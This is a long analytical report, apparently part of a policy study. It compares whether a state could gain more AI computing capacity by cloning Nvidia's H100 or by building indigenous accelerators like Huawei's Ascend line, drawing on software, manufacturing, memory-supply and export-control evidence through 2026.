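Kernels that give the right answers may still run slowly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes kernels that divide work among an Nvidia chip's processing blocks and let groups of blocks exchange data directly. It also discusses the waste when the last round of work fills only some of the blocks. A job split into 132 equal pieces, one for each block of an H100, would need two rounds on the single-die clone sketched earlier, which would have 94 blocks in use. The job would then take twice as long, rather than the 1.4 times expected from the number of blocks alone.

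Large models also need many accelerators working together. An H100 has 18 high-speed links. In a standard eight-accelerator server, these connect to four switch chips, which let any accelerator send data to any other at full speed. Each switch has about 25 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it on the same process as the H100. To copy the switch, a state would need another stolen design, another redesign and another mask set. Engineers could instead wire eight clones directly together, but each pair would then share two links instead of up to 18. Smuggling the switches might be easier, since a state would need only half as many of them as accelerators.

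Slow links would waste much of the clone's computing power. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) profiled the training of a DeepSeek model on Huawei's accelerators and found that communication took 52% of the time the devices spent running kernels. A clone team could use Huawei's network, one of the company's strengths, but would have to replace the clone's link circuits and rewrite Nvidia's communication libraries.

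### When Nvidia updates or withdraws its software

Nvidia could not take back software that a state had already copied. The drivers and libraries would keep running on the clone, but it would soon need new kernels for new models. After DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, even Nvidia's own inference software did not run it well, and SemiAnalysis had to repair part of the code.

The clone's owner could get many such fixes from open-source projects. According to Nvidia, the free inference program vLLM has instructions for running V4 on Hopper, the H100's generation, as well as on Blackwell. As long as many people use genuine H100s, the software maintenance they do will cover much of what the clone needs.

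That help would decline as the H100 aged. Nvidia dropped its 2017 generation, Volta, from new releases of CUDA in 2025. If it supports Hopper for the same eight years, support will end in 2030, about when the first clones would appear. New models may also use number formats that the H100 cannot process directly. DeepSeek stores many of the weights in V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, as 4-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on older AMD accelerators, where unpacking those numbers in software adds work. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic either. Huawei's Ascend 950 does, so in this respect it already suits new models better than an H100 clone would.

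Nvidia could also try to block clones. A new driver could require a valid attestation report before starting, or Nvidia could encrypt its libraries so that only chips with a factory key could run them. A capable state could probably patch out the check, or extract a key from one genuine chip and decrypt the libraries for all its clones. But it might have to repeat this for every release, and it would always get usable software later than Nvidia's other customers.

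### How far Huawei's software has come

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, which it first released in 2018, eleven years after CUDA. The best-known sign of trouble with CANN came in August 2025, when the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Earlier that year, Chinese regulators had encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site. Semafor also attributed the model's delay to the failure in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

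DeepSeek's own publications do not confirm the R2 story, but they are a better guide to what followed. A week after the Financial Times report, DeepSeek said it had designed the number format of its V3.1 model for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", according to Fortune (2025). Later, *DeepSeek-V4* reported that the company had validated a new method of spreading a model across many chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The method ran general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, and the company released the CUDA version of the code.

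That validation covered one technique and does not establish which chips trained V4. Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. If Huawei is right, Ascend has gone from a reported failure to a partial success in about a year.

The change has been faster for running finished models. TrendForce reports that several Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and Cambricon, supported V4 on the day of its release. Companies other than Nvidia used to take months to support a new model. The Chinese chipmakers had a head start, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, which reported before the launch that they had the model and that Nvidia and AMD did not.

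The software also had faults despite launch-day support. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910s, one a compressed text model that graded other models' answers and the other a version that could also read images. Yu had to make twelve corrections to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM and turn off several features that would have made it faster. One fault corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. Others stopped the server under heavy load, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The text model's throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell with more.

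Both models eventually ran correctly. Yu found that features often worked alone but failed in combinations that Huawei had not tested. Yu chose workloads that exercised the least mature parts of the software, so a simpler model would probably have caused less trouble. The study covers one server and an older generation of Ascend, but it gives a fair idea of how much trouble CUDA compatibility would save.

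The Shenzhen team showed that skilled programmers can close part of the gap. It further trained V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4, on Huawei's Ascend 910C. With the published open-source set-up, the system used 11.67% of the chips' theoretical throughput. The team raised this to 34.22%, nearly tripling the work done by the same hardware, by changing how it divided the model among the chips, moving some work between the accelerators and the ordinary processors, and rewriting the slowest kernels. AuraKernel, an AI agent the team built to optimise Ascend kernels, did part of the tuning. If such agents become good at this, they will erode CUDA's advantage over the software for every rival chip.

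Huawei is also trying to get more people to improve CANN. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised that Huawei would make most of CANN open source by the end of 2025, but would open only the interfaces of the compiler and virtual instruction set. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* later described CANN as open source. In *Ascend* (2025), Huawei announced that it would supply 30,000 development boards a year and contribute code to PyTorch and vLLM. According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), Huawei began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters overseas on November 30, 2026. These sales should bring it more users and bug reports.

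### Running CUDA programs on other chips

A chip designer can also make CUDA programs run on its own hardware without copying Nvidia's chips. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics processors and accelerators, offers a tool that converts CUDA source code to run on its platform. MetaX built its software so that programmers can recompile CUDA code with few changes. Hygon based its software on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, whose programming interface closely follows Nvidia's.

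This approach works best when programmers have the source code. Nvidia distributes many of its best libraries only in compiled form, and its licence forbids translating compiled CUDA programs for other companies' chips. A state could ignore the licence, but the designer would still have to write replacements for the libraries or translate machine code, which is much harder.

AMD's ROCm software has a CUDA-like interface. SemiAnalysis found that it did not run V4 well in the first days after the model's launch, and that AMD's engineers greatly improved its performance within a month. The familiar interface helped them get programs running, but they still had to tune the kernels for AMD's hardware. Chinese designers would have to tune kernels for their own chips with each important model.

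CUDA code was hard to translate for Huawei's older Ascend chips because they used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a whole block of numbers. CUDA is built on SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes instructions for one thread and the chip runs thousands of threads that can read scattered data and follow different branches. Programmers often had to reorganise a CUDA kernel completely to move it to an older Ascend.

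The Ascend 950 supports both models. Xu says it can also fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512, which wastes less bandwidth when the data a program needs is scattered. This should help with the kernels the Shenzhen team had the most trouble with on the 910C. Those kernels pick out parts of a long text, and the 910C's computing units sat mostly idle while it gathered the data.

Even with SIMT, the 950 can't run compiled CUDA programs because its instruction set is still different from Nvidia's. Megaobzor's *Huawei прокачала Ascend 950PR, чтобы конкурировать с NVIDIA* cites unnamed sources who say that the 950PR works better with CUDA software, which is weak evidence. The new design may even cause delays at first. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* suggests that customers may be slow to adopt Huawei's largest Ascend 950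 systems, partly because they have to redesign their software.

Newer programming languages may matter more than translation. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's specialised kernels in TileLang, a language that compiles for several companies' chips. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei released native TileLang support for the Ascend 950, along with libraries for arithmetic and for communication between chips. The arithmetic library uses the same commands as DeepSeek's existing library for Nvidia chips, so developers can keep much of their code when they switch. CUDA is still the reference, because DeepSeek designed its TileLang kernels to match the results of hand-written CUDA kernels bit for bit.

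### How much of the advantage would remain by 2030

The utilisation figures give a rough estimate of how much CUDA helps. Meta reported using 38–43% of its H100s' theoretical throughput when training its largest Llama 3 model. If a CUDA-compatible clone reached 40% on the Shenzhen team's job, it would do 3.4 times as much work per unit of rated throughput as the Ascend system did at first. After the team's improvements, the advantage would be only 17%. This comparison favours the clone, because Llama 3 has a simpler structure than V4 and is easier to run efficiently.

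A clone project started in late 2026 would probably reach production between 2030 and 2032. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to begin training models on the Ascend 950DT in 2027, so CANN would have three to five years of heavy use before the first clones arrived. A reasonable guess is that CUDA's advantage over CANN will by then be worth 10–30% in performance for companies with expert programmers. A clone could easily lose that much by running kernels tuned for the original chip on hardware that doesn't quite match it. Smaller users would gain more from CUDA because they are more likely to need a rare combination of features that nobody has tested on Ascend.

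The advantage could last longer if Chinese companies can buy plenty of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reports that they still prefer Nvidia when they can get it, and training models on CUDA does not help Huawei find the faults in CANN. Tight export controls make a clone more attractive in the short run, but they also push China's best programmers to improve the software that would make a clone unnecessary, which could shorten the advantage.

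## Huawei's Ascend chips as evidence on the indigenous route

Huawei cannot legally buy chips from TSMC or high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, yet it sells hundreds of thousands of accelerators of its own design. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the rated throughput of an H100, and Huawei's total output in 2026 will probably be less than 4% of Nvidia's. More than 40% of that output depends on foreign memory, and much of Huawei's earlier production also used logic dies from TSMC.

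### From TSMC to SMIC

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, and TSMC made it on a 7 nm-class process. The United States then barred foundries that use American equipment from making chips for Huawei without a licence. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025).

Huawei still owned the design but had no factory that could make it. When SMIC's 7 nm-class N+2 process was ready, Huawei used it first for a phone processor. Tom's Hardware considers this order sensible because the phone chip's die was only 107 mm², while that of the 910B, Huawei's second-generation accelerator, was 665 mm². SMIC could improve its process on the small chip before attempting the large one. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC began increasing production of the 910B in the third quarter of 2024, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying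 Huawei.

Moving Ascend production to SMIC was easier than moving an H100 would be. SMIC's N+2 process is about as dense as TSMC's first 7 nm process, so the 910B's die probably grew only about 5%, to nearly 700 mm². An H100 die redesigned for SMIC's N+3 would grow by about 21%.

### The dies that came through Sophgo

Huawei was getting the dies for its 910Bs from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that placed the orders. For a time, many observers mistakenly believed that SMIC was already making a large share of the 910Bs.

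TechInsights exposed the arrangement in autumn 2024, when it took apart a 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending chips to China if they were 7 nm or below and could be used for AI. On January 16, 2025, the department added Sophgo companies to its trade blacklist, citing "a risk of diversion to Huawei" in its Federal Register notice (2025).

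Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained vary. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million, according to Claims Journal. TrendForce reported that sources told the think tank CSIS it was more than two million. The House Select Committee on China says only that Huawei obtained "millions" in 2023 and 2024.

The value of the orders suggests that the higher estimate is reasonable. Epoch AI puts it at roughly $500 million, which would buy about 53,000 wafers at the 2020 model price of $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer. Those wafers would hold about 4.3 million dies of this size, so three million working dies would mean a yield of 70%, and two million a yield of 47%. TSMC had been making 7 nm chips for years, and an accelerator with spare blocks could plausibly reach 70%.

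The dies saved Huawei a lot of time. At the defect density in Epoch's phone-chip example, only about 14 of the 80 dies on a SMIC wafer would have no fatal defect. If spare blocks covered half of each die, about 34 would work. SMIC would have needed 90,000 to 210,000 wafers to make three million dies. At 20,000 wafers a month, this would have taken China's entire advanced output for four to eleven months.

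US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Two people told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more, though the government had taken no public action by then. In December the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable. It is unclear whether TSMC has paid a fine.

The department has since tightened the checks that foundries must make on their customers. But the House Select Committee on China warned in August 2026 that the rules still did not make clear whether TSMC could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without those checks. Another front company might be able to use that route.

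### What the 910C teardown found

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, puts two 910B dies in one package. It entered mass production in the first quarter of that year, according to TrendForce. It performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 80% of an H100's rate.

In October 2025 TechInsights announced that it had taken apart several 910Cs. It concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies, and it found an older type of HBM and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). In its December letter, the House committee said the evidence suggested that Huawei's flagship chip was made in Taiwan and South Korea. That goes a little further than the teardown, which covered only a few samples, since other 910Cs may contain dies from SMIC.

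Still, Huawei might have needed few of SMIC's dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and that 80% of packages worked. That production would have used about 1.9 million dies. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch expects for 2026 would bring the total to about three million, the number Heim estimates TSMC supplied.

This calculation leaves out the 910Bs Huawei made earlier in 2024, which must have used some of the TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would have run out of dies by September 2025 if SMIC had not started making more. JP Morgan estimated that Chinese factories would supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025, and SemiAnalysis thought they could deliver as many as 1.2 million in the fourth quarter alone. Nobody outside Huawei knows how many 910Cs contain SMIC dies, so the number sold is poor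 evidence of what SMIC can make.

### Why the 950 has smaller dies

The 950 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing, because Huawei expected to rely much more on SMIC for it. It has two logic dies made on N+3, each about 400 mm², while the 910C has two of about 665 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller dies to improve yield.

The table applies the defect density from Epoch's phone-chip example to both designs. It assumes that any fatal defect ruins a die.

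| | Two 665 mm² dies | Two 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
| Dies with no fatal defect | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Pairs per wafer | 7 | 25 |

The smaller dies give Huawei about three and a half times as many pairs of dies per wafer. Each 950 counts as about 0.5 H100-equivalents, while a 910C counts as 0.8, but a wafer of 950 dies still provides more than twice as much computing capacity as a wafer of 910C dies. If spare blocks covered half of each die, the advantage would fall to about 1.6 times. The example comes from SMIC's older N+2 process, and yields on N+3 may be worse. A higher defect density would increase the advantage of small dies.

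By this count, Huawei's newest accelerator, the 950, is weaker than its predecessor, the 910C. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 950, because Epoch uses 8-bit operations for the 950 and 16-bit operations for the 910C, which cannot process 8-bit floating-point numbers directly. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100. It can also perform 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300.

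The 950 also uses a lot of power for its speed. Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which carries one 950PR, draws 600 watts, according to TrendForce. The H100 draws 700 watts and does about twice as much 8-bit arithmetic.

### Two kinds of memory

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, and Huawei intends it mainly for processing prompts, where slow memory matters less. The 950DT has up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s and is for training and generating answers.

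Huawei announced in September 2025 that the 950PR uses HBM of its own design, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. TrendForce also described the memory on the Atlas 350 as HBM. Epoch AI disagrees, because a purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules that are too far from the logic dies to be HBM and look more like LPDDR. CXMT, the most likely Chinese supplier, was also making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR when the 950PR entered production.

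The specifications support Epoch's view. The 910C gets 3.2 TB/s from 128 GB of ordinary HBM, twice the bandwidth the 950PR gets from the same capacity. However, Epoch allows that CXMT may have built Huawei something between the two types, which Huawei could still call HBM. Huawei has its own HBM designs, and it plans to present one at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026).

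Either way, Huawei could easily use a much more plentiful type of memory in one version and save its best memory for the other, because it controlled the whole design.

### Has the 950DT shipped?

Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip is in use, but the company is not yet supplying its large training systems in volume. Huawei had planned to release the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, but UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reports that it put the chip into service on its own cloud in August. A 950DT cluster for overseas customers, costing about $150 million, began operating in November (ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026)). DeepSeek says it serves its customers on 950DT machines, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

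Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said recently that 950DT "supernodes" were still in testing. A supernode connects hundreds or thousands of accelerators through a fast network to work on one job. Xu expected to supply these systems in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. UDN reports that some companies that ordered 950DTs in October and November will wait until the second half of 2027.

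DeepSeek's results suggest that the 950DT is more useful than its rating implies. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts the chip's rated 8-bit throughput at 17% of that of Nvidia's GB200. But when generating answers for DeepSeek's users, each 950DT produced about 30% as many tokens as a GB200 at the same speed per user. It processed prompts about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip. UDN reports that Chinese media compared DeepSeek's data with Nvidia's published tests and put the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200.

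These results come from a company that tuned its model and software for the chip. The chip also has half a GB200's memory bandwidth, which helps with generating answers but would help less in training.

### How many Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million in 2025, and Epoch expects 5.9 million in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also far faster, so its 2026 output comes to about 23 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei.

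Epoch treats memory as the main limit on Huawei's production. For each source of memory, it estimates the supply and how many chips of a suitable type Huawei could build with it.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR or similar, from CXMT | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| 910C | HBM stockpiled before the US ban or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | About 340,000 |
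| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

The unit numbers come from Epoch, and the last column shows them multiplied by the chips' ratings. Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units and 43% of the computing capacity. Without these chips, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's.

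The individual rows are uncertain, especially those for smuggled memory, and the 750,000 figure comes from a report of Huawei's planned shipments. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, but both figures may rely partly on Huawei's plans. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei would reach at most 6% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei has given a few figures that outsiders can compare with the estimates. At its annual conference in September 2026, it said customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had 384 chips, the size of Huawei's standard system, that makes more than 384,000 910Cs, which is well within Epoch's count.

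Forecasts of the logic die supply are harder to reconcile. JP Morgan forecasts a 2026 supply equivalent to 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm². After packaging losses, that would be enough for about 580,000 Ascend 950s, but Epoch expects 1.07 million. The two forecasts would roughly agree if JP Morgan had assumed the low yields of 700 mm² dies, because the same wafers would yield about twice as much working silicon if cut into 400 mm² dies. If the bank instead meant silicon area, Huawei may be short of logic dies as well as memory.

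Huawei has enough demand for its Ascend chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia (2026). That is half of all the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### The roadmap to 2028

Huawei published a three-year schedule in September 2025 and, a year later, moved part of it forward. The table combines the original plan, reported by TrendForce and in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, with the new dates in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Throughput is in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

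| Chip | Original date | Latest date | Throughput | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | In production by April 2026 | 1,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | In use since August 2026 | 1,000 | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2,000 in the original plan | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2,000 in the original plan | No figure |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | About 4,000 if it doubles again | 14.4 TB/s |

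Huawei has met or beaten its dates so far, which is a good sign for the rest of the schedule. It has also raised some of its targets. Tom's Hardware reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance will be double what the company had earlier indicated.

But an early launch does not guarantee large numbers of chips. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, and Huawei reportedly expects to rely largely on Korean HBM for it. Stan (2026) notes in *HBM smuggling* that The Next Web had not verified this report.

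The planned improvements also depend mostly on putting more silicon in each package. Epoch AI expects the 970 to have four times the 950's performance but calculates that SMIC's next process will provide only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre. If nothing else improved, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, compared with 800 mm² in the 950, and a wafer would provide only about 20% more computing capacity than it does now. Huawei could do better by designing more efficient circuits or raising the clock speed.

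Even on this schedule, the 970 would arrive about four years after Nvidia's B200, which it would nearly match. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next supernode connects up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72. Every chip in Nvidia's system can communicate with every other at full speed, but in Huawei's, data for a distant chip passes through several shared links. Performance therefore depends on how well programmers place related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

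### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei is the largest of many Chinese accelerator designers. JP Morgan estimated that Cambricon, next in line for SMIC's capacity, would get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also expanding production of their own chips, according to Epoch AI.

Tom's Hardware reports that almost all the Chinese designers have used TSMC at some point and that some still do. Those that remain eligible can order only simpler chips, with up to 30 billion transistors on a 16 nm-class process. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made on a much denser process.

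China has many companies that can design an accelerator, so it has less need to steal a design than it would if Huawei were the only one. It also has more engineers it could recruit for a clone project. But another design, stolen or original, would not give China more wafers or memory.

### What a clone team could learn from Huawei

The four years between Huawei's loss of TSMC and the expansion of 910B production at SMIC are a poor estimate of how long it takes to redesign a chip. Huawei spent part of that time waiting for SMIC to develop a suitable process, and it had less reason to hurry while TSMC was supplying Sophgo. A clone team could start with N+3 already in production, but it would have to learn a design that Huawei's engineers would already have known, and fit it to a process less dense than the original's.

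Huawei kept using TSMC dies after SMIC had begun making 7 nm-class phone chips in 2023, which suggests that SMIC's large dies were too few, too expensive or not yet good enough. But the Sophgo orders do not prove that SMIC could not make the 910B, because Huawei might have bought better and cheaper dies abroad even if it could have had every die made at home.

A clone team would have more trouble using a front company. TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators, so its engineers might well recognise an order for one of Nvidia's designs, even if the team had removed the governance logic. TSMC had no such reason to recognise the design in Sophgo's orders. The team might have more success with Samsung or Intel, but it would first have to redraw the layout for their processes.

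The 950 also somewhat supports the case for cloning. It performs about 1.25 trillion 8-bit operations per second per square millimetre of logic die. An H100 redesigned for N+3 would manage about 2 trillion at its original clock speed, or between 1.4 and 1.8 trillion after the power-related slowdowns estimated earlier. Nvidia's design would therefore probably get more 8-bit arithmetic out of SMIC's silicon than Huawei's does. The 950 would be faster at 4-bit work, with about 2.5 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, because the H100 would have to do that work at its 8-bit speed or slower.

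Huawei's greatest advantage over a clone team may be its freedom to change the design. When it had to rely on SMIC, it made the dies smaller, and when HBM was scarce, it built a version that could use other memory. A clone team could make the same changes, but each one would make its chip less like the original and Nvidia's software harder to reuse.

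## Clone or indigenous chip: a worked comparison

If a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production, as it did in 2026, H100 clones could provide up to 2.4 times as much computing capacity as Huawei's Ascend 950DT from the same memory. Under less generous assumptions, the gain is closer to 20%, and Huawei could eliminate that gain by changing its own chip. The clones would also arrive four to six years late. A state with stolen design files would probably do better to use them to improve its own accelerators.

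### The three routes side by side

The re-implementation in this table is an H100 redesigned for SMIC's N+3 process, with its processor split across two dies. The indigenous chip is the Ascend 950DT.

| | Exact copy | Re-implementation | Indigenous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first volume | No realistic date, because SMIC would first have to reproduce TSMC's process | Four to six years, with one to three respins | In use since August 2026 |
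| Engineers | Few chip designers, but a large process-development team | About 500 | Huawei's existing teams |
| Development cost | Mostly the cost of the new process | $270–570 million | Perhaps $280–540 million for a new 5 nm-class design |
| Output per wafer | Unknown | 15 chips, or 15 H100-equivalents | 25 chips, or 12.5 H100-equivalents |
| Memory | The same type as the original | Five stacks of a type the original supports | Whatever Chinese companies can make |
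| Software | Nvidia's, if the firmware runs | Nvidia's, with new firmware and some slower kernels | Huawei's CANN |
| Successor | Another theft and another new process | Another theft, or a team that has learned to design its own | A new generation planned every year to 2029 |

SMIC cannot make the exact copy, so the rest of the comparison leaves it out.

Re-implementation and an indigenous chip cost about the same, and a government could afford either. They differ more in what happens after the first chip. At its September 2026 summit, Huawei added an Ascend 980 for 2029 to its schedule and said each generation would roughly double the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Its engineers can reuse their circuits, tests and compilers in each generation. A clone team would finish with one chip and a good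 understanding of another company's old design. If it then stole a newer design and started again, its second chip would appear eight to twelve years after the first theft.

Huawei can also design its memory and processor together. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a Huawei memory stack with 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4 and four times as many as the memory an H100 uses. Huawei bonds whole wafers directly to each other, with five stacked on a control die, instead of running copper through the layers. This might let it avoid some of the export-controlled tools that make those copper connections.

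The details come only from a conference programme, and the method has a serious drawback because a manufacturer that bonds whole wafers cannot discard the bad dies first. If 80% of the dies on each of the five wafers worked, only about a third of the stacks would contain five good ones. If Huawei raises the yield, it can design an Ascend chip with an interface that matches this memory, whereas an H100 clone would need a new memory controller to use it.

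### A year limited by memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to get 23 million GB of Chinese HBM in 2026, enough for either 240,000 Ascend 950DTs or up to 288,000 H100 clones. The Ascends would provide as much computing capacity as 120,000 H100s. Clones that ran as fast as the original would provide up to 2.4 times as much.

This is the best case for the clone, because it assumes that the memory makers supply shorter stacks. If they supplied the 24 GB stacks that the 950DT uses, there would be enough memory for only 192,000 clones, and their advantage over the Ascends would fall to 1.6 times. If the clones also had to run at 70% of the original's speed to stay within its power limit, they would provide 134,000 H100-equivalents, 12% more than the Ascends.

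The clone has a smaller advantage per logic wafer. At the defect density used earlier for SMIC, and assuming any fatal defect ruins a die, a wafer yields about 30 good 500 mm² dies, enough for 15 clones, or about 50 good 400 mm² dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. The clones provide 15 H100-equivalents and the Ascends 12.5, a 20% advantage for the clones. At 70% speed, the clones would provide 16% less than the Ascends.

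Most of the clone's gain therefore comes from having more computing power per gigabyte of memory. This helps training more than generating answers, which depends more on memory bandwidth. The 240,000 Ascends would have a combined bandwidth of 960,000 TB/s at their rated 4 TB/s each. The 192,000 clones would have 643,000 TB/s at the H100's 3.35 TB/s, a third less. CXMT's memory may be too slow for the Ascend to reach its rating, but at ordinary HBM3 speeds the clones would still have about 18% less bandwidth, unless the team redesigned their memory interface to run faster than Nvidia's.

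### How Huawei could get the same gain

An indigenous chip doesn't need so much memory for its computing power. Huawei could put four 950 logic dies in a package with the same four memory stacks. Each chip would then match the H100's throughput and have 96 GB of memory. At ordinary HBM3 speeds, it would have 3.3 TB/s of bandwidth, about the same as the H100. The 2026 memory supply would be enough for 240,000 of these chips, or 240,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 192,000 for clones with 24 GB stacks.

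The four dies and four stacks would cover about 2,000 mm², slightly less than those in Huawei's 910C. Huawei's engineers would have to redesign the links between the dies, but they would already understand the rest of the chip. The main drawback would be the extra wafers. At 12.5 packages per wafer, 240,000 packages would need 19,200 wafers, twice as many as the same number of ordinary 950DTs. Epoch AI similarly warns that leaner designs in general could move the bottleneck from memory to SMIC.

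Huawei can also use its spare wafers to make chips without HBM. The 192,000 clones would take 12,800 wafers, while the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 9,600. Huawei could use the remaining 3,200 wafers to make 80,000 of the 950PR version, which uses slower memory. That would add 40,000 H100-equivalents and bring the Ascend total to 160,000, so the clone's advantage for work that tolerates slow memory would fall back to 20%.

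Under Huawei's published plans, its chips do not get leaner at first. The table lists specifications from Tom's Hardware and ServerNews alongside those of the H100. Throughput is in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Expected | Throughput | Memory | Throughput per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 2026 | 1,000 | 96 GB | 10.4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 288 GB | 6.9 |
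| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 192 GB | 10.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 288 GB | 12.5 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 384 GB | 18.8 |
| H100 clone, five 24 GB stacks | 2030–2032 | 1,979 | 120 GB | 16.5 |
| H100 clone, shorter stacks | 2030–2032 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 24.7 |

The 960DT will match an H100 on paper in early 2027, years before any clone could. But each one uses so much memory that 23 million GB would equip only 80,000 of them, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese HBM stayed scarce, Huawei would get more computing capacity by continuing to make the smaller 950DT. Huawei may have chosen the larger memory because it is useful for running big models.

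By 2029 the Ascend 980 should do more arithmetic per gigabyte than a clone with 24 GB stacks. A clone with shorter stacks would stay ahead of the 980 at the H100's full speed, but at 70% of that speed its ratio would fall to 17.3, slightly below the 980's.

### Which conditions favour cloning

The next table shows how the 2026 result changes under different assumptions. Outputs are in H100-equivalents. The comparison ignores packaging losses on the logic dies, which would affect both routes.

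| Assumption | Clones | Huawei's chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones have shorter stacks and run at full speed | 288,000 | 120,000 | 2.4 |
| Clones use 24 GB stacks | 192,000 | 120,000 | 1.6 |
| Clones use 24 GB stacks and run at 70% speed | 134,000 | 120,000 | 1.1 |
| Clones use 24 GB stacks, and Huawei makes 950PRs from the wafers it saves | 192,000 | 160,000 | 1.2 |
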